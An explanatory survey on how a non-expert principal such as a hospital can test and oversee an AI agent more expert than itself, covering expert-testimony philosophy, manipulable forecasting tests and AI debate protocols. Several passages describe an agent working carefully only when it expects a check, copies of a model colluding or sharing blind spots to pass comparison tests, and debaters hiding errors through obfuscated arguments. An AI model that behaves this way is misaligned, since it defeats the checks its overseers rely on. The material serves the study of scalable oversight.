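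An AI agent could take every profession's exams, but passing them would be weaker evidence of expertise than it is for a person. A medical exam tests a small part of what a doctor needs to know. It works because people who can pass it have nearly always spent years around patients and learned much that the exam leaves out. An AI system may know the tested part without the rest. Exams also stop being useful when the agent knows more than the examiners. If an exam measures agreement with the field, an agent that has correctly rejected one of the field's basic beliefs will lose marks.

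### Interests and biases

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, it makes sense to believe the other. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap may not be due to bias alone, since companies may have chosen to sponsor studies of their better drugs, but a novice who knew who had paid for a report would still have good reason to read it differently.

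Guerrero thinks that philosophers have relied too much on evidence about experts' interests. Almost every expert wants money, influence or a good name, so we learn nothing new from finding out that a car dealer wants to sell cars. He separates four questions that a novice may need to answer: whether someone is an expert, whether they are more expert than a rival, whether they are sincere, and whether a particular piece of advice is reliable. Credentials help mainly with the first two. He argues that we shouldn't believe an expert by default when their interests differ from ours. He doubts that even true advice from such an expert gives us knowledge, because we could easily have received false advice and not known the difference.

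The best reply is that an expert can have different interests from ours without having any interest in misleading us. Guerrero himself says that being reliable may be the best way for an expert to build a reputation. A mechanic who advises against an expensive repair is giving up money, so this advice deserves more trust than the opposite advice. Moreover, Guerrero's conclusion is about advice that the novice has done nothing to investigate. He thinks that institutions can do much to make experts reliable, for instance by making them share the consequences. His example is the airline officials in China who oversaw the work of protecting the airline's computers from date errors and then had to be in the air at midnight when the year 2000 began, which could reassure even passengers who didn't understand the software.

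Levy objects that scientists also have incentives, because many depend on grants, and that a novice can't tell whose incentives distort the evidence more. This is a serious problem when every expert in a field has the same incentives. A single AI agent raises a similar problem, because its supplier has the same interests in every field where the agent works. A hospital that hires a pharmacologist and a statistician can hope that they don't both have a reason to favour the same drug company. If one agent does both jobs and has learned to favour that company, the bias could affect both the drug model and the statistics.

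However, such a bias may be easier to find in an agent than in a human doctor. The hospital can submit the same case twice, changing only the name of the drug's manufacturer, and see whether the recommendation changes. A human doctor would remember the first case. This test requires no medical knowledge, but it can only detect biases that someone thinks to look for.

### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice who can't answer a question may still be able to check an expert's answer later, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. If someone repeatedly makes correct predictions of this kind, a novice can conclude that they have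 some special way of knowing, without understanding what it is.

Repairs work in a similar way, because an untrained person can see that a broken air conditioner is running again. Goldman adds that luck is often an implausible explanation for success. A doctor has tens of thousands of medicines to choose from, so a guess would rarely cure anyone. But some tests can be passed without knowledge or luck, since theorems show that an uninformed forecaster can choose forecasts that are sure to pass them.

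Levy points out that some visible results reveal little. New brake pads may work well even if you didn't need them, which is the problem of credence goods again. In harder cases, experts disagree about what happened even afterward. Levy mentions estimates that the 2008 recession led to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the wealthy countries of the OECD, and also evidence that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. If experts can't agree on how many people died, a novice can't use the death toll to check their predictions.

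Levy concedes that some records are easy for anyone to read. But he says disputes with such records tend not to last, so if the criterion were useful we would already have used it. This is the weakest part of his argument, because it applies to old public controversies, in which the easy evidence has already had its effect. Most people who need an expert want to know something like whether to hire a certain surgeon or use a computer system that came out last month, and nobody has yet looked at the record. The people who read that record still have to trust that it is accurate. But they can start by trusting that the count is honest, which both sides of a dispute may accept, and end up with justified trust in an expert.

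Guerrero wants records of experts' integrity as well as their success. They would show, for example, whether an expert had faked data, hidden unwelcome results, or kept repeating a claim without answering its refutation. He proposes that a neutral body run a public database with a file on each expert. He worries that for most experts the information is patchy or doesn't exist.

An AI agent's track record is much easier to check. Goldman remarks that a juror can't leave the courtroom to investigate a witness's past. A hospital, however, can test an agent on a thousand old cases before relying on it. It must make sure the agent hasn't seen the outcomes and repeat the test when the supplier changes the model, since the new version may have different weaknesses under the same name. Of Goldman's five sources of evidence, track records lose the least value when the expert is a single agent working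 in every field, but they cover only questions whose answers eventually become known.

### From checked fields to unchecked ones

Suppose the agent has answered 200 questions that the hospital could check, and got 190 right. How far this supports its other answers depends on how the 200 were chosen. If the hospital chose them at random from all the agent's work after the agent had finished, ordinary sampling implies that the agent's accuracy on all of that work is probably between 91% and 97%. The hospital can make this estimate without understanding any of the work.

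To do this, the hospital must be able to check whatever question the draw picks. If nobody can check some of the work, the sample will leave it out, and the hospital has to assume that the agent does equally well there. That assumption may be wrong, because questions are easy to check when the result comes quickly, when there is one clear answer, or when many people have solved similar problems, and all of these also make a question easier to learn. Developers also train models by rewarding answers that a program can mark, so a model may have had the most practice on the kind of work that people can check.

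Uneven ability weakens the inference further. Suppose two agents each average 90% across ten fields, but one scores between 88% and 92% in every field while the other scores 100% in eight and 50% in two. In an eleventh field that resembles the first ten, 90% is a good estimate for the steady agent. The hospital should expect the uneven agent to score either near 100% or about 50%, and it can't tell which. Asking another thousand questions in the same ten fields wouldn't help, because the hospital lacks evidence about how ability varies between fields.

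We expect a person's success in one field to be weak evidence of ability in another, which is why a brilliant physicist's opinions on vaccines deserve no special weight. An agent doesn't have to specialise as people do, so if it has done well in fifty unrelated fields, we have better reason to expect good work in a fifty-first. The hospital can test this expectation by setting aside one checkable field, predicting the agent's score there from its scores in the others, and comparing the prediction with the actual score. If such predictions keep succeeding, even for fields unlike the rest, the expectation has real support. That support would be stronger if some of the tests combined several fields, as the dosing plan does.

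The hospital can also test the agent as in Goldman's eclipse example, by recording its predictions about hearing loss now and comparing them with what has happened to the patients a year later. This gives the hospital a track record for answers that nobody could check when the agent gave them. Some answers can never be checked this way, though, such as whether a patient would also have recovered on half the dose.

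All of this assumes that the agent works the same way whether or not anyone will check. If it doesn't, even a long record of checked work shows only how it performs when checked. A restaurant that cleans its kitchen only before inspections can pass every one. An AI agent could do the same without wishing to deceive. If its training rewarded it for passing tests, it may have learned to work thoroughly only when there is a test to pass.

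The usual remedy is to check work at random, so that the agent can't tell which work will be checked. But if the agent is capable enough to know which work nobody can check, surprise checks on other work don't show how it behaves on that work. A delayed check can help if the agent didn't expect it, for instance when a new laboratory method makes old answers testable. Otherwise the principal needs some other reason to believe that the agent behaves the same way whether or not its work can be checked.

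### Whether an AI system can be an expert or an authority

Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to answer new questions in it. Philosophers disagree about whether any AI system could meet this definition. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue that none could, because expertise requires a relation to understanding that accuracy alone doesn't provide. They are responding to scholars who proposed deferring to AI systems because their predictions are so accurate. They apply their conclusion to language models too, and allow AI at most a weak kind of authority in certain contexts.

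The opposite view often starts from an analogy with human experts. Ross (2024), in *AI and the expert*, points out that people reasonably defer to specialists whose reasoning they couldn't follow, and suggests asking when AI may acceptably be opaque in a similar way. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, rejects the idea that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust from laypeople. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer that the analogy was meant to show that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert, and they find that Boisseau's objections don't defeat this claim. They add that the same system might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Duede argues instead that neither our reasons for relying on instruments nor our reasons for relying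 on experts can fully explain why we should believe that deep learning is reliable.

Part of this dispute is about words, and a principal doesn't need to settle that part. Bell suggests treating AI systems as if they were human witnesses wherever that helps to answer a question, without deciding whether they really have beliefs or intentions. But Ferrario and colleagues' point about understanding matters in practice, because someone who understands why a method works is more likely to notice when it stops working. If an AI system produces correct answers without anything like that understanding, its record is a poorer guide to how it will perform on unfamiliar cases.

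Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that scientists can trust colleagues whose work they don't understand because those colleagues can answer for what they do, whereas an AI system can't. *Of opaque oracles* counters that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, if trustworthy people have established its reliability for the purpose at hand. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, similarly argues that we can trust AI systems we can't explain if we have a sound inductive basis for that trust. Laboratory measurements provide that basis for protein shapes, but Koskinen's worry remains where nobody can make the corresponding measurements.

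Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems may be authorities and asks how far their users should defer to them. Under preemptionism, users should replace their own reasons with the authority's verdict. A simple example supports this view. Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, a hospital pharmacist is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the agent is right in about 89% of cases, so a pharmacist who followed their own opinion would usually be wrong.

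But those figures describe an average case. If the pharmacist knows that a patient's kidneys failed this morning and the agent doesn't, the average says little about this patient. For reasons like this, Lange prefers a view on which the agent's answer counts heavily but doesn't replace everything else the user knows. Users should defer by default, and should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

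- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system has plausibly not considered.

Lange thinks few current systems easily qualify for this kind of deference, though some narrow tools for reading medical images come close. The rule suits a pharmacologist who uses such a tool, because a specialist can recognise all four situations. A hospital manager could learn that two systems disagree, but might not know which unusual facts about a patient are relevant. If an agent's work goes beyond anything people have been able to validate, the rule's first condition always applies. The manager then has no grounds for deferring to the agent, and no opinion of their own to use instead.

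## Mathematical results on testing a forecaster one cannot match

A manager who can't follow an agent's reasoning can still keep a record of its answers, which is simple to score when each answer turns out right or wrong. But experts often give probabilities. If an agent puts a patient's risk of hearing loss at 30%, neither outcome shows that the figure was wrong, so the manager has to compare many forecasts with what happened. The danger is that an *uninformed forecaster*, who knows nothing about the process being predicted, could choose forecasts that pass the test. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys the literature on this danger, which grew out of surprising results about forecasting rain.

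### The calibration test

Suppose a forecaster announces the probability of rain every morning. A tester with no theory of the weather can collect all the days with a forecast of 70%, check whether it rained on about 70% of them, and do the same for every other forecast. A forecaster who passes is *calibrated*. The statistician Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that someone who forecasts the true probabilities is sure to pass in the long run, as Pomatto explains in the lecture *Calibration and Approachability*.

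Calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so the first forecaster scores a perfect 0 and the second scores 0.25.

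The second forecaster knew that half the days would be wet, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing the proportion of wet days in advance.

### How to pass while knowing nothing

The idea is easier to see with a test that checks only whether the average forecast matches the share of rainy days. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes a simple way to pass it. The forecaster says 50% on the first day. Each day after that, the forecaster compares the sum of all forecasts so far with the number of rainy days, then forecasts 100% if the sum is too low and 0% if it is too high. Whatever the weather, the sum never differs from the number of rainy days by more than 0.5.

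The calibration test is harder to pass because it scores the days with each forecast separately. Any fixed rule can fail, since it might rain on exactly the days when the rule gives a forecast below 50%. Foster and Vohra treat the test as a game against Nature, an opponent who picks the weather. The forecaster loses with a fixed rule but can win by randomising. Nature may base the weather on every earlier forecast, but not on today's random draw.

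Pomatto sets out a version with only two forecasts, 25% for any chance below half and 75% for any chance above it. The forecaster can keep two tallies:

- The "too high" tally goes up by one when a dry day follows a forecast of 75%, and down by one when a wet day does.
- The "too low" tally goes up by one when a wet day follows a forecast of 25%, and down by one when a dry day does.

To pass, the forecaster has to keep both tallies small compared with the number of days. The forecaster can safely say 75% if the "too high" tally is zero or less, and 25% if the "too low" tally is zero or less. When both are positive, the forecaster chooses between the two forecasts at random, with probabilities set by the tallies. For example, if "too high" is at 6 and "too low" is at 3, the forecaster says 25% with probability 6/9 and 75% with probability 3/9.

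This works because the sum of the squared tallies grows slowly. Here the sum is 36 + 9 = 45. If it rains, there is a two-thirds chance that "too low" rises to 4, making the sum 52, and a one-third chance that "too high" falls to 5, making it 34. The average is 46. If it stays dry, the sum becomes 40 or 58 with the same chances, and the average is again 46. Whatever the weather, the sum, counting only positive tallies, grows by at most one a day on average. After 10,000 days it averages at most 10,000, so each tally will typically be around 100 or less, which is 1% of the days.

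It therefore rains on at least about half of the 75% days and at most about half of the 25% days. The same method works with finer forecasts. The forecaster needs only the past results and a source of random numbers.

### The general theorem

One might hope that a cleverer test would catch this forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that none will if four conditions hold:

- The tester starts with no view of the process, so any pattern of weather is possible.
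- The test must be likely to pass a true expert, meaning someone who forecasts the true probabilities, whatever those are.
- The tester sees only the forecasts made along the way, and not what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently.
- The forecaster knows the test.

If a true expert passes such a test with probability 95%, an uninformed forecaster can pass with a probability arbitrarily close to 95%, whatever outcomes occur. Collecting more data doesn't help. Olszewski and Sandroni's result covers tests that must reject a bad forecaster at some definite date. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extends it to tests whose verdicts depend on an endless record, and the proof covers all Borel tests, a very broad mathematical class.

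The proof returns to the game against Nature. A forecaster who knew which random process Nature had chosen could forecast its true probabilities and pass 95% of the time, because the test has to pass true experts. The minimax theorem of game theory says that, in suitable games, a player who can randomise does as well without seeing the opponent's strategy as they would after seeing it. Olszewski and Sandroni show that the theorem applies to this game, with a loss that can be made as small as one likes. So a single random way of forecasting can pass nearly 95% of the time, whichever process Nature chooses.

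Much of the difficulty comes from the second condition. If rain really is like the toss of a fair coin, nobody can do better than the person who says 50% every day and scores 0.25, so a tester who fails that person is failing a true expert. A tester who doesn't know how predictable the weather is can't tell whether the person is ignorant or is right to be uncertain.

Keeping the test secret helps only partly. Olszewski and Sandroni show that the theorem still holds if the tester picks a test at random and the forecaster knows the probability of each test. But no single strategy can pass every test of this kind, so a forecaster who doesn't know those probabilities may fail.

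Hu and Shmaya (2013), in *Expressible inspections*, found that when tests and strategies are limited to ones a computer could carry out, some test does resist manipulation. This applies to an AI agent because it is a computer program. The calibration test can still be manipulated, though, since the tally method takes only a little arithmetic.

### Forecasts for events that never happen

Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg first showed that there are tests that true experts pass and ignorant forecasters can't. These tests drop the third condition. Before any data arrive, the forecaster must submit a complete theory, which gives the probability of the next event after every possible history.

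Pomatto's example uses white and black swans. The tester finds the smallest positive whole number n for which the theory gives less than a 5% chance that the first n swans are all white but a later one is black. The theory fails the test if that happens, so a true theory fails less than 5% of the time.

An uninformed forecaster can draw a theory at random, and each theory has its own n. But however the forecaster randomizes, some number is larger than nearly all the possible n's. If that many white swans appear and then a black one, nearly every theory the forecaster might have drawn will fail.

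Two theories show why the tester needs forecasts for events that never happen. Theory A gives every swan a 99% chance of being white, so its n is 299. Theory B is the same, except that if the first ten swans are white, all later ones are certain to be white. Its n is 5. If the first black swan is the seventh, B fails and A passes, even though both gave the same forecast for every swan observed and differ only about what would have followed ten white swans.

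A human weather forecaster can't write down a forecast for every possible history. A fixed copy of an AI agent comes much closer to supplying such a complete theory, because the tester can give it invented histories and record its forecasts. But the tester can try only some of the infinitely many histories, and the swan test can't catch any forecaster if the first swan is black.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, apply the same idea around infinitely many sequences, so that an uninformed forecaster fails on many more sequences. They don't claim that an uninformed forecaster is likely to fail or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth, and they don't recommend the test.

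### Comparing two forecasters

A more practical approach is to compare the forecaster with a rival. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) showed that a simple test can identify which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities. The test multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened and selects the forecaster with the larger product. The tester needs no prior knowledge and no forecasts for events that never happen, and can reach any desired reliability in a fixed number of periods.

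The uninformed forecaster could pass the earlier tests by responding to the record. Here they must match someone who knows more and whose next forecast they can't predict. As *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) summarises the result, either the test picks the informed forecaster or the uninformed one's forecasts were close to the informed ones.

Such a test shows which forecaster is better, but not whether either is good. Kavaler and Smorodinsky give an example in which each day has an independent 50% chance of rain, one forecaster always says 60%, and the other always says 10%. After five wet days and five dry ones, the product of the probabilities the first forecaster gave to the actual outcomes is about 135 times the second's. A tester who took this as proof of expertise would trust a forecaster who gives the wrong probability every day.

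Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, test each forecaster's calibration given what the others said. If one forecaster repeatedly puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% when another puts it at 30%, at least one of them must fail, because unemployment can't have risen in both 40% and 30% of those periods. A true expert passes this test whatever the others do, while a false expert tested alongside a true one fails for all but a small set of possible processes, in a technical sense of "small".

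If none of the forecasters is informed, one of them may still pass. A stricter version of the test prevents two from passing together, again with exceptions that are small in a technical sense, but it fails some true experts. It also works only if the forecasters don't coordinate their random choices. If they do, they can act as one forecaster and all pass.

Two AI systems that always give the same forecasts would have the same effect without conspiring, because the test becomes ordinary calibration when the forecasters never disagree. Comparison works only if the second forecaster is informed and reaches its forecasts independently. A hospital could ask a pharmacologist to forecast the same patients' hearing loss. Even if the pharmacologist knew less than the agent, the hospital would learn whether the agent was better. If the hospital had no outside expert to ask, it would have to use another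 AI system, and it would need some reason to think that the second system knew something the first didn't.

### A tester with a view of their own

The tester can also act as the rival. In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, Stewart (2009) assumes that the tester has beliefs about which processes are likely and updates them as data come in. For example, the tester might believe that the chance of rain is the same every day and start out treating every possible value of that chance as equally likely. After 7 wet days out of 10, Bayes' rule gives a forecast of (7 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or about 67%.

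To pass, the expert must, in the long run, assign a higher probability than the tester to what happened. The expert's forecasts must also not approach the tester's too quickly. Without this second rule, someone could pass by making a few risky forecasts, getting ahead by luck and then copying the tester forever. According to the tester's beliefs, an uninformed forecaster is certain to fail. A true expert fails only if the tester's forecasts approach the truth so fast that the expert has little to add.

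The general theorem does not apply here because the test may now fail some true experts, as long as the tester thinks those cases unlikely. A hospital could check whether the agent predicts hearing loss better than a forecast based on the rate among its past patients. But the protection depends on the hospital's beliefs. If it expects 10% of patients to lose some hearing and a change of drug has raised the rate to 20%, anyone who predicts 20% for every patient will do better than the hospital's forecast.

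A tester can also rule out some processes without having beliefs about the rest. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) consider processes whose future frequencies an expert can learn from data. The expert has to name a date by which they will have learned enough to predict those frequencies sharply. True experts pass this test, and uninformed ones can't manipulate it.

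### Contracts that pay by results

The principal could offer a contract that only a real expert would accept, instead of judging the forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni show that, under the conditions of their theorem, a contract that combines a reward with a penalty for failing a test doesn't screen out uninformed forecasters. If every informed expert would accept the contract, so would an uninformed forecaster, even one who assumes the worst about the data.

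*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) also uses a rival forecaster. It proposes a contract that pays each forecaster their own Brier score minus the rival's, plus a small bonus, with scores measured so that higher is better. Nobody can expect to outscore the true probabilities, so an informed forecaster expects to earn at least the bonus. An uninformed forecaster who fears that the rival is informed and judges the offer by its worst case will refuse it. The contract works even with a single outcome. But if two uninformed forecasters give identical forecasts, their scores cancel and both collect the bonus. A hospital that offered this contract to two copies of one AI model could pay both bonuses every time without learning whether the model is informed.

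Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, propose a test that doesn't require a rival expert. They define expertise as the ability to find things out rather than as already knowing the probabilities. Under their contract, the expert receives a fixed sum, names the outcome they think least likely, and incurs a penalty if that outcome occurs.

Suppose a treatment has either a 75% or a 25% chance of success, the payment is 45 and the penalty is 100. A charlatan who thinks the two theories are equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, so he expects to lose 5 and refuses the contract. A specialist may begin with the same opinion but know how to run a pilot study that points to the right theory three times out of four. That cuts the chance of the penalty to 37.5%. If the study costs 5, the specialist expects to gain 2.5 and signs the contract.

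An overconfident charlatan will also sign the contract. Someone who is 90% sure of one theory, for no good reason, puts the chance of the penalty at only 30% and expects to gain 15. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter charlatans of every possible belief. To set a large enough penalty, the principal must also have some idea of how much research helps and what it costs. With an AI agent, the supplier would sign the contract, so the contract would partly test how well the supplier knew its own product.

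### A record in many fields

These theorems are about probabilities and apply when the tester has to accept "50%" as a possible expert answer, so they don't make every track record worthless. An agent that gets 190 of 200 yes-or-no questions right can't have done so by randomising cleverly. The tester can demand this accuracy when the questions have definite answers that an expert could know.

These results show that an uninformed forecaster could pass, but they don't show that any AI agent forecasts this way. However, a model that developers rewarded only for calibration might learn to adjust its percentages without learning much about the patients.

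Testing an agent in each field separately catches ordinary mistakes that a combined record would hide. For example, an agent that says "80%" and is right 100% of the time in cardiology and 60% of the time in contract law looks calibrated if the tester pools equal numbers of forecasts from each. But Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, showed that a forecaster who knows a list of calibration tests can pass all of them at once, even if the list is infinite. A strategic forecaster could therefore still look calibrated in every field.

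The tally method works only if the forecaster sees each result before making the next forecast. A hospital can prevent this by collecting forecasts for 200 unrelated patients before revealing any outcomes, so that the agent has no record to respond to. The agent could still look calibrated by forecasting the usual rate of hearing loss for every patient, so the hospital should also check whether the agent's Brier score is better than the score those forecasts would get. If it is clearly better over enough patients, the agent knows something about which of them are at risk.

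## Mathematical results on checking an answer one could not have found

Some answers take only minutes to check, whereas a hospital has to wait months to score a forecast of hearing loss. To check a finished sudoku, a person confirms that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. A child who could never have solved the puzzle can do this. Mathematicians have worked out how far this advantage of checking over finding extends, and what the checker has to do.

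### From a sudoku to an interactive proof

One answer to a question can be easier to check than another. A completed sudoku is easy to check, but if the solver says that the sudoku has no solution, there is no finished grid to look at. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, a logical formula with many yes-or-no variables. If an AI system says that some setting of the variables makes the formula true, it can prove this by giving the setting. For the claim that no setting works, nobody knows a kind of proof that is always short.

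Asking an expert questions can help when she has no proof to show. Suppose a colour-blind man has two socks that look the same to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her again and asks whether he did. She will always be right if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. If she passes 20 rounds, he has good reason to believe her, even though he still can't see the colours and hasn't asked a third person with normal sight.

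In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. The verifier can be convinced of a true claim but will very probably reject a false one, whatever the prover answers. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time.

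Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the classical results need the whole task in exact mathematical form. Most of what an expert agent does doesn't have that form. A long legal contract, for example, is correct only if every passage is, and the correctness of a passage is a matter of human judgement. The theory treats such judgement as an *oracle*, which answers questions but whose inner workings nobody can see. Shamir's result doesn't carry over to computations that consult an oracle.

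### What a second prover adds

In their 2018 paper *AI Safety via Debate*, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. A single prover can hide a false step in a part of the argument the verifier doesn't check, but in a debate, an opponent who wants to win will point it out. They proved that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE this way if both sides argue as well as possible. Chen and colleagues point out that this result still holds when the computation consults an oracle.

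*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work for a large software change. One AI system writes the change and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value. The writer defends the function line by line, and the reviewer disputes one line, which relies on a library of existing code. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that a different version is installed, so the human judge only has to look up a version number.

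### Checking one step in a million

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure called cross-examination to limit how much the judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of the computation. The other, Bob, either accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step.

For example, suppose Alice has to add 3, 8, 5, 9, 4 and 7, and says the total is 38. She must write down her running totals, which are 3, 11, 16, 27, 31 and 38. Bob points to the fourth, and the judge sees that 16 + 9 is not 27. The later additions are correct, since 27 + 4 is 31 and 31 + 7 is 38, so a judge who checked only those would have found nothing wrong. But a wrong total requires at least one wrong step, because correct steps from the right numbers lead to the right total. If Alice has made no mistake, any step Bob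 points to will pass.

The theorem is about computations made of *gates*, tiny steps that each turn two bits into one. A computation of about a million steps might have 2²⁰ gates, or 1,048,576. The judge reads:

- 20 bits to learn which gate Bob disputes, since 20 bits are enough to number 2²⁰ gates
- 3 bits from Alice's record, namely the gate's two inputs and its output

That is 23 bits in all. In general, for a computation with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, so a thousand times as many gates adds only about ten bits. This can't be improved much, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the input. The debaters save no work, though, since Alice still writes a million entries and Bob has to find the bad one.

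The judge must also know what each gate is supposed to do, and the theorem assumes that everyone has the plan of the computation. Cross-examination therefore checks whether Alice followed the plan but not whether the plan was right. Bob would have found no faulty gate in the hospital's dosing program, because the mistake was in its specification. To catch that mistake, the debate must also require Alice to write down and defend the assumption that clearance stays constant for three days.

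### What has to be true of the work and the debaters

Cross-examination needs work that Alice can split into steps. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) warns that some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. An agent that has studied millions of patient records might correctly predict that a patient's kidneys will fail without having any chain of steps to write down. This problem could be common. Lechner and colleagues argue that AI is likely to surpass people more through what it has learned about the world than through raw computation, while the theory of debate mostly assumes that computation will be the larger advantage.

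Bob must also be able to find the mistake. The 23-bit result holds for debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open questions what happens with weaker debaters and whether real language models would need so few queries. Using two copies of one model makes the debaters equally able, but Bob may then overlook a mistake for the same reason that Alice made it, in which case the wrong answer wins although neither side has lied.

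Finally, the debaters must be true opponents. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that if one side's gain isn't the other's loss, the debaters have a reason to cooperate at the expense of accuracy. Even true opponents might both do best by lying. Chen and colleagues note that debate relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not hold in every setting.

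### Mistakes that neither side can find

Writing out every step is impractical for very large tasks, so in many versions of debate Alice divides her claim into a few smaller ones. Bob picks one to dispute, Alice divides that one, and so on until the judge can decide. Beth Barnes reported a serious weakness of this approach in *Debate update* (2020), after tests with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater can often build an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal mistake that is very hard to find.

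For example, a computer can quickly tell that a huge number isn't prime, even if the number is the product of two large primes and finding them may be practically impossible. Suppose Alice falsely says that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten statements is false but not which one. If he guesses, he will probably pick a true one, and if he guesses right, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones and he has to guess again.

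*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) offers a partial remedy. Bob gives a probability for Alice's overall claim and for each of her smaller claims, and no longer has to find the mistake himself. Alice must then show that one of his probabilities is too high or too low. In the example, Bob can say that the number is certainly not prime and that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Whichever range Alice picks, it probably contains none, so Bob was off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides it again, he will probably be off by 1 point. Alice's reward depends on the size of the errors she exposes, so she gains very little by hiding the mistake from everyone, including herself.

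The drawback is that an honest Alice can also lose. Suppose her argument has ten independent steps that must all be right, and all of them are. If Bob gives each step a 93% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 48%, even though no single estimate is far off. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in the probabilities of their parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability in 2026, after three researchers found an error in the main theorem and then joined as authors. When no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true.

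*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of exposing her, and after ten checks his chance is about 95%. If Alice had said that 50 papers support the claim, a single bad one would overturn it and Bob would have to check them all. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that an argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses if he is right.

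Honesty is now each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. The protocol can greatly reduce the amount of checking. If Alice's claim rests on three levels of such majorities, there are almost a million papers at the bottom, but each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false statement. But if every part of a plan has to be right, Bob's random choice saves nothing compared with checking every part. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box.

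### When the judge is wrong

Most of this theory does not allow for a mistaken judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that work on debate and on single provers usually treats human judgements as defining what is correct. If all pharmacologists shared a false belief about a drug, the hospital would get the answer that follows from that belief, even from a perfect debate.

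*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead assumes the person may carry out a check wrongly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person misapplies it. If these rates were 20% and 10%, a false claim would pass one check at most 30% of the time, and five independent checks about 0.2% of the time. But someone who misunderstands the check will probably get all five wrong. A principal without a domain peer may also have no way to measure the two rates.

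Redundancy can make a cheating prover easier to catch. Chen and colleagues study computations whose result stays the same even if a small share of the human answers are wrong, for instance because several people answer each question and the majority counts. Here the principal may not need a second prover. If the result changes only when more than 5% of the answers are wrong, a cheating prover must falsify more than 5% of them, and 60 random checks will catch at least one false answer about 95% of the time. When the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tested a related method on simple image tasks, but notes that the verifier could have estimated those results by sampling, without a prover.

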